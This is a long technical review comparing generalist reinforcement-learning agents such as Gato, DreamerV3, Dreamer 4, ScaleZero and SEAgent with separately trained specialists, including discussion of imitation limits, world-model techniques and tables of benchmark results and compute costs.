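Gato's release started an argument about whether it was a step towards general intelligence. In *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a machine-learning practitioner asked whether Gato did anything beyond *distillation*, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. If not, it would be no more of a generalist than a cloud drive that holds hundreds of separate agents and a short program that picks one. The practitioner thought it was clear that Gato had succeeded at distillation and had not shown anything more. Oliver Sourbut was more cautious in *Gato's Generalisation*. He thought Gato might be a new and advanced distillation technique, but that the Gato paper did not contain enough information to tell.

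Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, took the opposite view. Earlier networks that learned several Atari games together had performed badly because the games interfered with one another, and researchers had needed careful engineering to get even mediocre results. Branwen argued that such failures of multi-task learning had largely vanished, even in a network as small as Gato. OpenAI's early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, had often lost to specialised systems too. He cared about whether the method would improve with scale.

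The experiments do not settle this. The critic claimed that the paper's tests of transfer were mostly or entirely negative, which is true of the robot appendix and Boxing but not of cartpole and assembly. Separate agents stored on a cloud drive would not have helped a network learn cartpole from a few demonstrations unless someone had picked a suitable agent and fine-tuned it.

The critic proposed finding the existing agent whose task is closest to the new one and spending all the computation on fine-tuning it. This would avoid training Gato, and the individual agents are usually smaller. Another participant replied that the original agents may not be available. The expert may have been a human, or a program that works only in simulation because it relies on information that a real robot lacks. In such cases only the recordings remain, and a network like Gato can learn from those. This is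 a good reason to train a network on recordings, but the network need not be broad. Reed and colleagues never fine-tuned the closest single agent. Their nearest equivalent was the same-domain network, which won on the robot arm and lost on cartpole and assembly. The critic guessed that the best training mixture lies somewhere between one closely related task and everything at once. The results are compatible with that, although the best mixture seems to differ from task to task.

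Branwen's claim is strongest if it means only that training one model on many tasks doesn't cause outright failure. Gato learned hundreds of tasks from one stream of tokens, with no separate component for each task, and performed most of them reasonably well. But sharing one model still hurt performance, unless a lack of training explains nearly all of the drop from 44 Atari games to 23.

Reed and colleagues compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the tasks in the training set. After the same number of training tokens, each larger network scored higher on average. Larger networks also needed fewer episodes to adapt to the simulated stacking task, although the middle one overfitted when given only one episode, learning its details at the expense of the task. These results support the prediction that a larger Gato would perform better. They don't show that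 the gap with specialists would close, because specialists may also improve with size, and the comparison didn't include specialists at each of the three sizes.

Reed and colleagues also averaged Gato's internal representations over short stretches of 11 tasks and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Each task formed its own cluster, as one would expect if the network stored its skills separately. But tasks from the same domain were close together, and cartpole was beside a related task although it had been held out of training. The map is compatible with both separate and shared skills, because any network that plays several games must represent them differently, and neighbouring clusters do not prove that experience of one task improves performance at the other.

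*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged, reasonably at the time, that Gato did not appear to fully benefit from its shared framework, though its creators expected further scaling to greatly improve generalisation. Later papers made stronger claims for agents trained jointly on several domains. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), for example, reported that its agent outperformed or closely matched some specialist systems. The Gato experiments can't show whether the benefit of joint training grows with task diversity, because Reed and colleagues compared only a few broad categories of data.

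### The imitation ceiling

Part of the gap between Gato and its experts comes from imitation training rather than the number of tasks it learned. In imitation training, the loss falls when the network assigns a higher probability to the expert's action, whether or not a different action would have scored more points. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore choose each action, including the bad ones, as often as the expert did in the same situation. Real imitators usually do a little worse than the expert because their small errors lead them into situations that the expert's recordings barely cover.

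The Atari-only network illustrates how training data can limit performance. It beat the average human in every game where the agents that produced its training data had done so. In the other seven games, both the network and those agents scored below the human average.

A network can beat an inconsistent expert's average by copying only the expert's good episodes, which is one reason to discard low-scoring ones. Another method is to keep the weaker episodes but label each one with its score, so that the network learns what good and bad attempts look like and can then be directed toward a high score. Reed and colleagues used this method when they fine-tuned Gato to stack unfamiliar shapes. Gato matched the expert after 10 demonstrations, exceeded it after 100 or 1,000, and dropped slightly at 5,000.

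That victory is less impressive than it sounds. As the LessWrong critic pointed out, the "expert" had trained only on the other set of shapes, so it was a baseline rather than the best available stacker. Gato had demonstrations with the shapes in the test. Those demonstrations came from the expert, though, so Gato did outperform the system it imitated. The margin was modest, and nothing in the method would let it keep growing. Reinforcement learning could allow further improvement, and Reed and colleagues say Gato could in principle be trained that way, but they used only imitation, for simplicity.

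The larger obstacle to a compounding advantage is the training that Gato's teachers need. Adding another Atari game in the same way means first training a new specialist for 200 million steps, however many games Gato can already play, so part of *c*(*n*), the resources needed to add one more task, never falls. Human demonstrations avoid the need for a specialist, and the blue-on-green task suggests that a pretrained network can make good use of less than three hours of them. But Reed and colleagues measured how much demonstration data was needed for only one such task, with only one pretrained network, so their result doesn't show whether a network needs less data for each new task as it learns more tasks.

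## What does DreamerV3 show about generalist models?

Gato learned control tasks by imitation, so it needed expert recordings for each one. DreamerV3 learns a task from scratch by trial and error, without expert recordings, and researchers can apply it to a new task without redesigning or retuning it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the 2023 preprint, and note that Gato cannot improve on its own.

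DreamerV3 is a general algorithm that works in many domains, but every network it trains is a specialist. In April 2025, Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* presented it as a step towards machines that can apply knowledge from one domain in another, and described previous programs as "specialists". The computer scientist Keyon Vafa was more accurate when he told the magazine that the paper was about "training a single algorithm". Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for many domains as future research, and Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, has since trained a joint model for 26 Atari games.

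The DreamerV3 experiments therefore test a general method against specialised methods. They contain no comparison between a generalist model and specialists.

### Learning inside a world model

A *world model* is a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions. DreamerV3 combines it with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. All three train while the agent plays:

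1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on the stored sequences. It compresses each observation into a short code, keeps a running memory of earlier ones, and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the observation from the code, so the code has to remain informative.
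3. Starting from a stored situation, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the actor picks again. After about 15 such steps, the actor and critic learn from the predicted sequence as if it had really happened.

Researchers call the third step *imagination*. The actor trains entirely on predicted sequences, and the agent needs real experience mainly to keep the world model accurate. Each predicted sequence lasts fifteen time steps, less than a second of Minecraft, so the critic has to estimate all later rewards. Each time step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.3%, so a reward 333 time steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

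### Coping with rewards of any size

Reinforcement-learning methods often need retuning for a new task because the numbers they handle, such as scores, vary so much between tasks. DreamerV3 scores 20 in Pong and about 940,000 in Video Pinball. Settings that suit errors of around 20 can make training unstable when the errors are in the hundreds of thousands.

The basic remedy is a function called *symlog*, which compresses large numbers, positive or negative:

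symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) · ln(|*x*| + 1)

DreamerV3's symlog function turns 1 into about 0.7, 1,000 into about 6.9 and −1,000 into about −6.9. If a network predicts 0 and trains with squared error, the correction it receives is proportional to the target, so a target of 1,000 produces a correction 1,000 times as large as a target of 1 does. After symlog, the ratio is about ten to one. The inverse function converts predictions back to the original scale.

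DreamerV3 applies symlog directly to observations that are lists of numbers. Rewards and returns (the totals of future rewards) can be uncertain, so the network instead assigns probabilities to a fixed series of values and predicts their probability-weighted average. The values run from about −485 million to 485 million, and the inverse of symlog sets their spacing. If two neighbouring values were 900 and 1,100, for example, the network would be trained to assign 50% to each for a reward of 1,000. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so large rewards no longer cause large corrections.

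*Return normalisation* balances exploration against reward. The actor gets a small, fixed-weight bonus for varying its actions. If returns run into the thousands, the bonus becomes negligible and the actor may stop exploring too early. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by the spread between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which a few extreme values can't distort. It never divides by less than 1, because when an agent has found almost no reward, dividing by a tiny spread would magnify random noise until it outweighed the exploration bonus.

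*Free bits* help keep the world model from discarding important image details, such as a ball only a few pixels wide. This can happen because training pushes the model towards codes that are easy to predict. Free bits stop this pressure once the mismatch between predicted and actual codes falls below about 1.44 bits. In earlier world models, researchers had to adjust the pressure by hand, using more for detailed 3D scenes and less for simple games where single pixels matter.

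Hafner and colleagues tested the techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. Every technique contributed to the average score, and the group that includes free bits contributed most. But a technique that was critical on some tasks often made no difference on others. DreamerV3 seems to work on a wide range of tasks partly because it combines remedies for many different problems, so it already has the remedy for whichever problem a new task has.

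### Results against tuned methods

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with the best published methods for each domain, many of them designed and tuned for that benchmark. They also ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm known to be robust, with the same configuration in every domain. The scores below come from their preprint.

| Domain | Tasks | Measure | DreamerV3 | Tuned rival | PPO |
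|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Median, human = 100% | 830% | 693% (MuZero) | 180% |
| Atari, about two hours of play | 26 | Mean, human = 100% | 125% | 105% (IRIS) | 11% |
| Procgen | 16 | Normalised mean | 66.0 | 64.9 (PPG) | 42.8 |
| DeepMind Lab | 30 | Mean, capped at human level | 71.4% | 66.3% (IMPALA) | 35.9% |
| Control Suite, from physical measurements | 18 | Mean reward | 754 | 733 (D4PG) | 215 |
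| Control Suite, from images | 20 | Mean reward | 786 | 705 (DrQ-v2) | 206 |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tests) | 23 | Mean | 66% | 60% (Boot DQN) | 49% |
| Minecraft | 1 | Total reward | 9.1 | 7.1 (IMPALA) | 5.1 |

The Control Suite means are calculated from the individual task scores because the preprint's tables swap the "mean" and "median" labels.

DreamerV3's lead over PPO is large in most domains, but its lead over the tuned methods is often small. On Procgen it beat PPG in only nine of the 16 games, and the preprint includes just one DreamerV3 run per game. For the journal version, Hafner and colleagues extended the Control Suite test that uses physical measurements as input and added a newer rival, TD-MPC2. On that test, they claim only to match the best methods.

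Specialised methods still clearly beat DreamerV3 on some tests. On Deep Sea, a BSuite test of exploration, Boot DQN achieved a perfect score and DreamerV3 scored zero. EfficientZero averaged 190% in the two-hour Atari test, although it used easier environment settings. In DeepMind Lab, the IMPALA agent in the table had ten times as much experience as DreamerV3. With a hundred times as much, IMPALA reached 85.1%, so DreamerV3's advantage there is faster learning, and these runs don't show which method would eventually score higher.

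DreamerV3's "one configuration" also varies somewhat between benchmarks. Hafner and colleagues set the *replay ratio*, which measures how many times the agent reuses its stored experience, to suit each benchmark's budget, and in the preprint it ranges from 32 to 1,024. The preprint also uses a network of 12 million parameters for the Control Suite and 200 million elsewhere. These adjustments are modest compared with designing a method for each domain. A more serious limitation is that the comparison with PPO gives both agents the same amount of experience but not the same amount of computation. PPO runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 does at a replay ratio of 32, because PPO reuses less of its experience.

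### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is the clearest test of whether the settings work on an unfamiliar task. Hafner told Scientific American that his team had built the algorithm without Minecraft in mind. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, craft a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, and make a series of better tools before digging deep underground. In each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, ending with the diamond. Each episode lasted up to 30 minutes in a new random world.

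All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. The established algorithms PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow never found any. Each DreamerV3 run took about nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent needed 720 graphics processors for nine days, as well as videos of human play.

The agent was still unreliable, getting a diamond in 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The researchers had also made the game easier by letting the agent break blocks faster and craft an item with a single command. Still, as far as Hafner and colleagues know, no earlier algorithm had collected diamonds without human data or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks.

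### Larger specialists also improve

Hafner and colleagues trained six sizes of DreamerV3, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on a Minecraft-like game called Crafter and on one DeepMind Lab task. Larger networks scored higher and needed less interaction to learn. Training more on each stored experience also reduced the interaction needed.

Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to come closer to its specialist teachers, but DreamerV3's single-task networks also improved with size. If a large generalist beats small specialists, at least part of its lead may therefore come from size. The DreamerV3 evidence covers only two environments, so it can't show how much a specialist would gain from extra parameters on other tasks.

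### Shared tuning, separate knowledge

With DreamerV3, developers can tune settings once and use them for many tasks. Suppose finding good settings takes as much computation as 50 training runs. A single task then takes 51 runs in total. If the same settings work on ten tasks, the average is six runs per task, and with 100 tasks it is 1.5. The average falls in the same way as in Baxter's formula, and it has a floor for a similar reason, since every task still needs one full training run.

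Later work suggests that this saving is real. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changes how the world model learns its codes but otherwise keeps settings close to DreamerV3's. It uses one configuration across all its benchmarks, including 20 Control Suite tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) trains DreamerV3-style world models for drone navigation in four environments. Their accuracy depended far more on architecture and training settings than on the environment, so one configuration could serve all four. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) provides a newer reference point than DreamerV3. It claims that its agent, tested on Atari, the Control Suite and the game Craftax, has the best data efficiency among world-model agents that do not plan ahead.

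DreamerV3's training time per task does not fall as tasks accumulate. According to the preprint, an Atari agent takes 7.7 days to train on one graphics processor, so training a separate agent for each of the 57 games takes about 440 processor-days, and the last game takes as long as the first. In the notation used earlier, the training part of *c*(*n*) is constant, as it must be when every network starts from random weights. This isn't evidence against a compounding advantage, because it doesn't show what would happen if the networks shared what they learned.

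If anything, DreamerV3 helps task-specific models compete with generalists. One practical argument for a generalist is that building a separate system for every task takes too much expert effort. DreamerV3 weakens that argument because it works with the same settings almost everywhere, at least for tasks with a good simulator and a clear reward.

Researchers can also use DreamerV3's method to train one network on several tasks, but the general method does not by itself produce a good generalist. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), a single DreamerV3 agent learned four small grid-world tasks one after another, including opening a locked door and crossing a gap in lava. It stored all its past experience and trained with the same weights throughout. As the title indicates, the agent's world model retained the old tasks, but its actor, which chooses actions, forgot how to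 solve them. The experiment tested retention, whereas a compounding advantage would also require each new task to become easier to learn.

### Dreamer 4: one model for 20 Minecraft tasks

DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations and less on learning to predict rewards. Reconstruction does not require a task, so a world model could in principle learn from any recording and then be used for many tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests a version of this idea with Dreamer 4, a transformer-based agent with 2 billion parameters.

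Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play and never interacted with the game during training. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to predict actions and rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore and crafting a stone pickaxe. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning inside its own world model, which allowed it to improve on the behaviour it had copied.

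The world model did most of its learning from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. They also trained a version with actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. For the Nether and the End, two regions that look completely different, this version had only video, yet it gained 76% and 80% of the full benefit there. What it had learned about the controls in one part of the game carried over to another, which is a form of positive transfer. But the test covers a single game and measures the accuracy of predictions, not success at tasks.

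The same Dreamer 4 network performs all 20 tasks, with an extra input specifying which one to attempt. That makes it a generalist within Minecraft, although it is a specialist compared with Gato. Most of the tasks are steps towards getting a diamond, and in the main test the agent works through them by following a fixed list of instructions, starting with collecting ten logs. Because the tasks share a network, those with large returns could dominate training. Dreamer 4 avoids this by learning only from whether an action was better or worse than expected, ignoring by how much.

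Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long episodes for each of several agents. All the agents below received the same list of instructions.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the Minecraft world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Full Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

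Gemma 3 is a general-purpose model that Google pretrained on text and images, using far more data and computation than the Minecraft world model used. Starting from Gemma 3 worked much better than starting from scratch, so broad pretraining helped, but pretraining on Minecraft video helped more. Closely related data also beat a broader mixture in Gato's robot-arm result. The Minecraft comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the two networks have different designs and the world model trained on all the Minecraft recordings, while the Gemma-based agent trained only on the parts that showed one of the tasks.

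Dreamer 4's diamond rate can't be compared directly with DreamerV3's 0.4% because the two were tested under different conditions. Dreamer 4 had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard and was trained without playing the real game, but it learned from human recordings and had twice as long per episode.

None of the agents was trained on just one of the 20 tasks. When Hafner and colleagues removed the task input from the imitation agent that started from the world model, its success with the iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. That agent still learned from recordings of all the tasks, but it had no labels to distinguish them and no instructions to follow during the test, so the drop shows the value of instructions. To find out whether the tasks help one another, researchers would have to train separate copies of Dreamer 4 on one task each, then on five, ten and 20, and compare their success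 on the tasks they have in common.

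## Can one agent match a set of separately trained agents?

The basic test of parity compares one shared network with a separate network for each task. The Dreamer 4 experiments did not include this comparison, but several teams have run versions of it on Atari games, simulated robots and office software. A network that learns all the tasks together from the start usually performs somewhat worse than the separate agents. Two systems from 2025, ScaleZero and SEAgent, roughly matched or slightly outperformed their specialists, but both used extra training to do so.

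### Early attempts on Atari

Early networks that learned several Atari games at once performed poorly because the games interfered with one another, as Branwen pointed out in the argument over Gato. Part of the problem was that score sizes differ between games, which DreamerV3 also has to handle. Errors in a high-scoring game cause much larger changes to the shared weights. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind used PopArt to rescale the learning targets for each game separately, so that no game dominated. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls PopArt promising in combination with the IMPALA agent, but notes that such methods typically need more than 200 million frames, which is over 900 hours of play.

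In 2022, Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google introduced the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which learned 41 Atari games from recordings without playing them. The recorded players ranged from beginners to experts, so the network learned to distinguish good play from bad and aim for high scores, as Gato did when it adapted to unfamiliar block shapes. During a game, it estimates which scores are possible, selects a high one and chooses an action consistent with it. This method beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In some games, the network's three best attempts beat the best score in the recordings.

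Across the 41 games, the Decision Transformer reached 126% of human performance. That is a good result for one set of weights, but far below the medians of 693% and 830% that MuZero and DreamerV3 reached with a separate network for each game. The comparison is rough because the games and the types of average differ. MuZero and DreamerV3 also learned by playing the games, while the Decision Transformer learned only from recordings, so sharing one network may explain only part of the gap.

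The Decision Transformer did better as a starting point for new games. Lee and colleagues held out five games and fine-tuned pretrained networks on 500,000 recorded steps of each, 1% of the available data. Every pretraining method they tried beat training from scratch with CQL, a standard method for learning from recordings. Pretraining also improved CQL, so the benefit did not come only from a better design. In contrast, pretraining had not helped Gato learn Boxing.

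Lee and colleagues also pretrained networks only to represent the game well, without learning to predict actions and returns, and those networks adapted less well. Some knowledge of how to act therefore seems to have carried over between tasks, whereas the theories of transfer described earlier assume that only a representation does.

### Larger shared networks for simulated robots

Simulated robots have different bodies, so a shared network has to handle inputs and outputs of different lengths. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) pads the shorter ones with zeros and ignores any outputs that a body doesn't use. The network also learns an *embedding* for each task, which is a short list of numbers that identifies the task. Similar tasks can have similar embeddings.

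Like DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 learns a world model, but it learns to predict rewards and long-run returns instead of reconstructing what the agent sees, on the theory that these predictions are what matter for control. To choose an action, the agent samples many short action sequences and uses the world model to estimate the total reward of each. It repeats this for several rounds, sampling closer to the better sequences each time, then carries out only the first action of the final sequence.

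When Hansen and colleagues used this method to train a separate network for each task, it outperformed earlier methods across 104 tasks. They also used it to train a generalist with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks, 50 from Meta-World and 30 from the DeepMind Control Suite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the normalised score on these 80 tasks rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. That is about 22 points for each tenfold increase in size, with no sign of levelling off.

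The experiment varies only the size of the shared network, so the rise shows that a small network is a poor generalist but not how the large one compares with specialists. A fair test would need 80 specialists, each either as large as the generalist or with about 4 million parameters, so that together they match its size.

Newt (2025), the successor to TD-MPC2, extends the approach to hundreds of tasks and adds language instructions. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a simpler agent, MR.Q. MR.Q also learns to predict the next state and reward during training, but only to improve its internal representation, and it doesn't plan ahead when choosing actions. After 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten of the benchmark's domains, and it kept its lead in runs of up to 50 million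 steps. Researchers usually test Newt at 100 million steps, so the main result, at 10 million, concerns early learning.

An agent with no predictive training matched or beat Newt in the four domains where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it. All of these agents are generalists, so the study can't show whether one agent can match a set of specialists. But it does mean that if Newt lost to such a set, the cause could be its algorithm rather than the sharing of weights.

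A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that specialists can benefit from the same improvements. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO on single tasks, using two simulated bodies and four network sizes. Ordinary PPO gained little from a larger network and sometimes got worse. Adding predictive training improved its performance at every size. Researchers who improve a generalist this way should make the same change to the specialists before comparing them.

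### ScaleZero: one agent against 26

Pu and colleagues ran a direct comparison, starting with UniZero, an agent that learns a world model and uses it to plan by searching through possible sequences of moves. When they trained a single UniZero network on eight Atari games, it mastered Pong, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to conflicts between the games' updates to the shared weights.

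They tried five kinds of change to the network and its training on these eight games:

- telling the network which game it was playing
- using a different type of image-processing network
- using a different way to keep internal values in range
- replacing parts of the network with a *mixture of experts*
- adjusting the updates from different games to reduce conflict

The mixture of experts helped most. In an ordinary transformer, every input passes through the same large blocks of weights. A mixture of experts replaces each block with eight smaller networks, called experts, and a ninth that processes every input. A router, trained with the rest of the network, sends each piece of input to one of the eight, so different games can use different weights. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning but did little for the hard games. Adjusting the weight updates gave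 inconsistent results and made each training step about 40% slower.

The final design, ScaleZero, combines the mixture of experts with a transformer for processing images and a standard way of normalising internal values. It is one network, but the routing makes it more like a set of specialists. Each game also has its own output layers, which together make up more than a fifth of the parameters in the Atari version.

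Pu and colleagues then trained ScaleZero on 26 Atari games and compared it with 26 UniZero agents, each trained on one game. The scores are percentages of the human reference.

| Agents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero agents | 38% | 21% |
| One UniZero agent for all 26 games | 31% | 16% |
| One ScaleZero agent for all 26 games | 39% | 16% |

Pu and colleagues take the higher mean as evidence of positive transfer. But the lead is one percentage point across 26 games, so a score 26 points higher in a single game could account for it. ScaleZero's changes raised the shared agent's mean from 31% to 39% but left its median at 16%, below the specialists' 21%. The improvement seems to have come mostly from large gains in some games.

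Pu and colleagues blame the lower median on a few games, such as Private Eye, that are hard to explore or mechanically unusual. This isn't very convincing, because a few very low scores lower a mean much more than a median. They also concede that some interference remains, which is a simpler explanation.

The specialists in this test were not especially strong either. DreamerV3's separate networks averaged 125% of human performance on the 26-game test, though the conditions were not identical. For instance, the games in the ScaleZero test randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Even so, a tie at under 40% of human performance is weak evidence that one agent can match the best specialists available.

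### Robots and text games

Pu and colleagues also compared ScaleZero with 18 UniZero specialists in the DeepMind Control Suite. The specialists had the higher mean score (787 to 770) and ScaleZero had the higher median (887 to 875), the reverse of the Atari pattern. Pu and colleagues emphasise the median here, calling it particularly informative for a generalist, although they emphasised the mean on Atari.

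The individual task scores are more informative than either average. The specialists scored higher on 11 of the 18 tasks, ScaleZero scored higher on five, and they tied on two. ScaleZero can score lower on most tasks and still have the higher median because a median depends only on the middle scores, which can come from different tasks for ScaleZero and the specialists. One of ScaleZero's two middle scores is 909, for making a two-legged walker walk, a task on which the specialist scored 955.

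Most of the differences are small. The largest is on the finger-spin task, where the specialist scored 811 and ScaleZero scored 574. ScaleZero's biggest win was on acrobot-swingup, where it scored 501 to the specialist's 400. Each result averages only two training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Overall, the shared agent nearly matched the specialists.

On four text adventure games, ScaleZero tied with the specialists in three and scored 280 against the specialist's 295 in the fourth, *Detective*. It learned the three easier games faster than the specialists did. It lagged in *Zork1*, the hardest, but began to catch up after about 150,000 interactions. Pu and colleagues suggest that it had learned language patterns and routines that were useful in several games.

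### What the tie cost

ScaleZero used considerably more computing time than the agents it was compared with. The figures below are the approximate training times that Pu and colleagues give, multiplied by the number of GPUs, which were all the same model.

| Benchmark | ScaleZero's training time | All specialists' training time | ScaleZero's parameters | Parameters per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
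| 26 Atari games | 48 processor-days | 7.6 processor-days | 366 million | 44 million |
| 18 control tasks | 16 processor-days | 2.3 processor-days | 340 million | 26 million |
| 4 text games | 12 processor-days | 2.2 processor-days | 250 million | 128 million |

On Atari, the single agent used about six times as much processor time as all 26 specialists together. It had about eight times as many parameters as each 44-million-parameter specialist, but a third of the roughly 1.1 billion they had combined. ScaleZero's router activates only some of the experts at a time, so each input takes less computation than the model's full size would suggest.

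It is unclear whether ScaleZero and the UniZero specialists had equal data. Pu and colleagues give the Atari budget as 400,000 steps in one place and 100,000 to 300,000 in another. A more convincing test of transfer would train each specialist with ScaleZero's larger design and a proportional share of its computing time. DreamerV3's specialists improved with size, so UniZero's might too.

A variant of ScaleZero stops training on a task once the agent's score passes a set threshold, and it adds small sets of new weights as training continues. On the control tasks, it matched the specialists with 71.5% of the interactions that ordinary ScaleZero needed. This reduction is useful, but it is measured against another generalist. A researcher training separate agents could also stop each one once it had solved its task.

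### Fast at first, then stuck

The result of a comparison can also depend on when training stops. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, found that a generalist agent trained on many variations of a task tends to learn faster at first but then stalls, while a specialist trained on a few variations can go on to reach a higher score.

Their explanation is that many tasks begin alike and differ later. For example, to push a chair to a target, a robot must first find and approach the chair, whatever its shape, so practice with any chair helps with this part. Later, the situations vary more, and the network has to learn new ones without forgetting the old.

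Jia and colleagues illustrate another difficulty with a simple maze. The agent starts in a corridor that splits into five branches, and a number tells it which branch contains the goal. The number makes no difference in the corridor, where moving right is always correct, so the network learns to ignore it. At the junction, the agent keeps going right and always reaches the middle goal. The researchers call this *catastrophic ignorance*. A specialist with only one goal avoids the problem because it never needs the number.

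They combine the strengths of both in three stages:

1. A generalist trains on all the variations until it stops improving.
2. Copies of the generalist become specialists, each practising a small group of the variations on which it did worst.
3. The generalist resumes training, with extra rewards derived from the specialists' successful attempts.

In all five runs in the maze, the final generalist did better than it had before the specialists helped. For most games in Procgen, which generates levels randomly, Jia and colleagues trained the generalist on 1,024 levels, then divided the 300 on which it did worst among 75 specialists. They report improvements on demanding tasks from Procgen and two simulated robotics benchmarks. Starting the specialists before the generalist's progress had stalled was less efficient, because it didn't make full use of the period when shared learning works best.

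A "generalist" in these experiments is often an agent that can play many levels of one game, which would make it a specialist compared with ScaleZero. The shape of its learning curve still matters to whether a generalist's advantage compounds. Shared learning gave the agent a head start, but its lead shrank as training continued, and it then fell behind.

### Merging specialists

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea in *SEAgent* to agents that operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Starting from a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of five programs: a code editor, an image editor, a media player, a presentation program and a word processor. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts, and trained that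 copy further with reinforcement learning on all five programs.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3% |
| One model trained directly on all five programs | 30.6% |
| Five specialists | 32.2% |
| Merged model | 34.5% |

Direct joint training, which shares one model from the start, scored 1.6 points below the specialists. Sun and colleagues also tested two older reinforcement-learning methods, and joint training was again slightly worse with both, by 0.8 and 2.2 points.

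The merged model beat the specialists in all five programs, but again by narrow margins, between 0.7 and 3.8 points. The percentages for the code editor are consistent with about 28 successes in 69 attempts for the merged model and 26 for the specialist. The merged model's lead in all five programs is more convincing than any single margin.

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to common sense that carries over between programs. The extra training could also explain it, since the merged model learned from the specialists' best attempts and then had another round of practice. More of the same practice might not have helped the specialists much, because their progress had levelled off after three rounds. But nobody trained a fresh model for each program to imitate that specialist's own successes and then practise again on that program alone. Without this control, it is hard to tell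 how much of the 2.3-point lead came from training on the other four programs.

Merging also requires more training as the number of tasks grows. Adding a sixth program in the same way would require a sixth specialist, just as adding an Atari game to Gato required a new expert. Jia and colleagues' method may reduce this training, because their specialists start as copies of the generalist and don't have to learn everything again.

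Merging specialists doesn't always produce a better agent. The robot-hand generalist in *UniDex-ViTac* learned from its ten specialists' successes but scored 26 points lower than they did. The gap ranged from 3.6 points for a bleach bottle to 46.8 for a mug. The comparison was unequal, because only the specialists had the object's exact position and a recorded human movement to follow.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a similar generalist that received the object's identity and exact position instead of a depth camera view. It succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the camera version. Not knowing the exact position is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The missing human movements could still explain much of the gap.

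The specialists' advantage would also be hard to use outside the simulator, where a robot doesn't automatically have an object's exact position or a suitable human movement to copy. The generalist ran on a real robot without further training and succeeded in 73 of 110 attempts.

### The comparisons side by side

The budgets differ so much between these studies that the results mean little without them. "Shared" means one network for all the tasks in a table row, and "separate" means one network per task unless otherwise noted in the row.

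| Study | Tasks | Budgets and conditions | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 41 Atari games | Shared agent learned only from recordings; the separate agents, from other studies, could practise | Separate, by a wide margin on a rough comparison |
| Hansen and colleagues | 80 simulated control tasks | Shared networks of 1 million to 317 million parameters | Largest shared network |
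| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Ten domains of control tasks and games | Two shared agents with equal experience | MR.Q matched or beat Newt |
| Pu and colleagues | 26 Atari games | Shared agent had about 6 times the processor time; unclear whether data were equal | Shared by 1 point on the mean; separate by 5 on the median |
| Pu and colleagues | 18 simulated control tasks | Shared agent had about 7 times the processor time | Separate on 11 tasks, shared on 5, with 2 ties |
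| Pu and colleagues | 4 text games | Shared agent had about 5.5 times the processor time | Separate on 1 game, with 3 ties |
| Jia and colleagues | Variations of games and robot tasks | Each specialist practised a few variations, starting from the generalist's weights | Shared early in training, specialists later |
| Sun and colleagues, direct joint training | 5 computer programs | Both sides started from the same pretrained model | Separate by 1.6 points |
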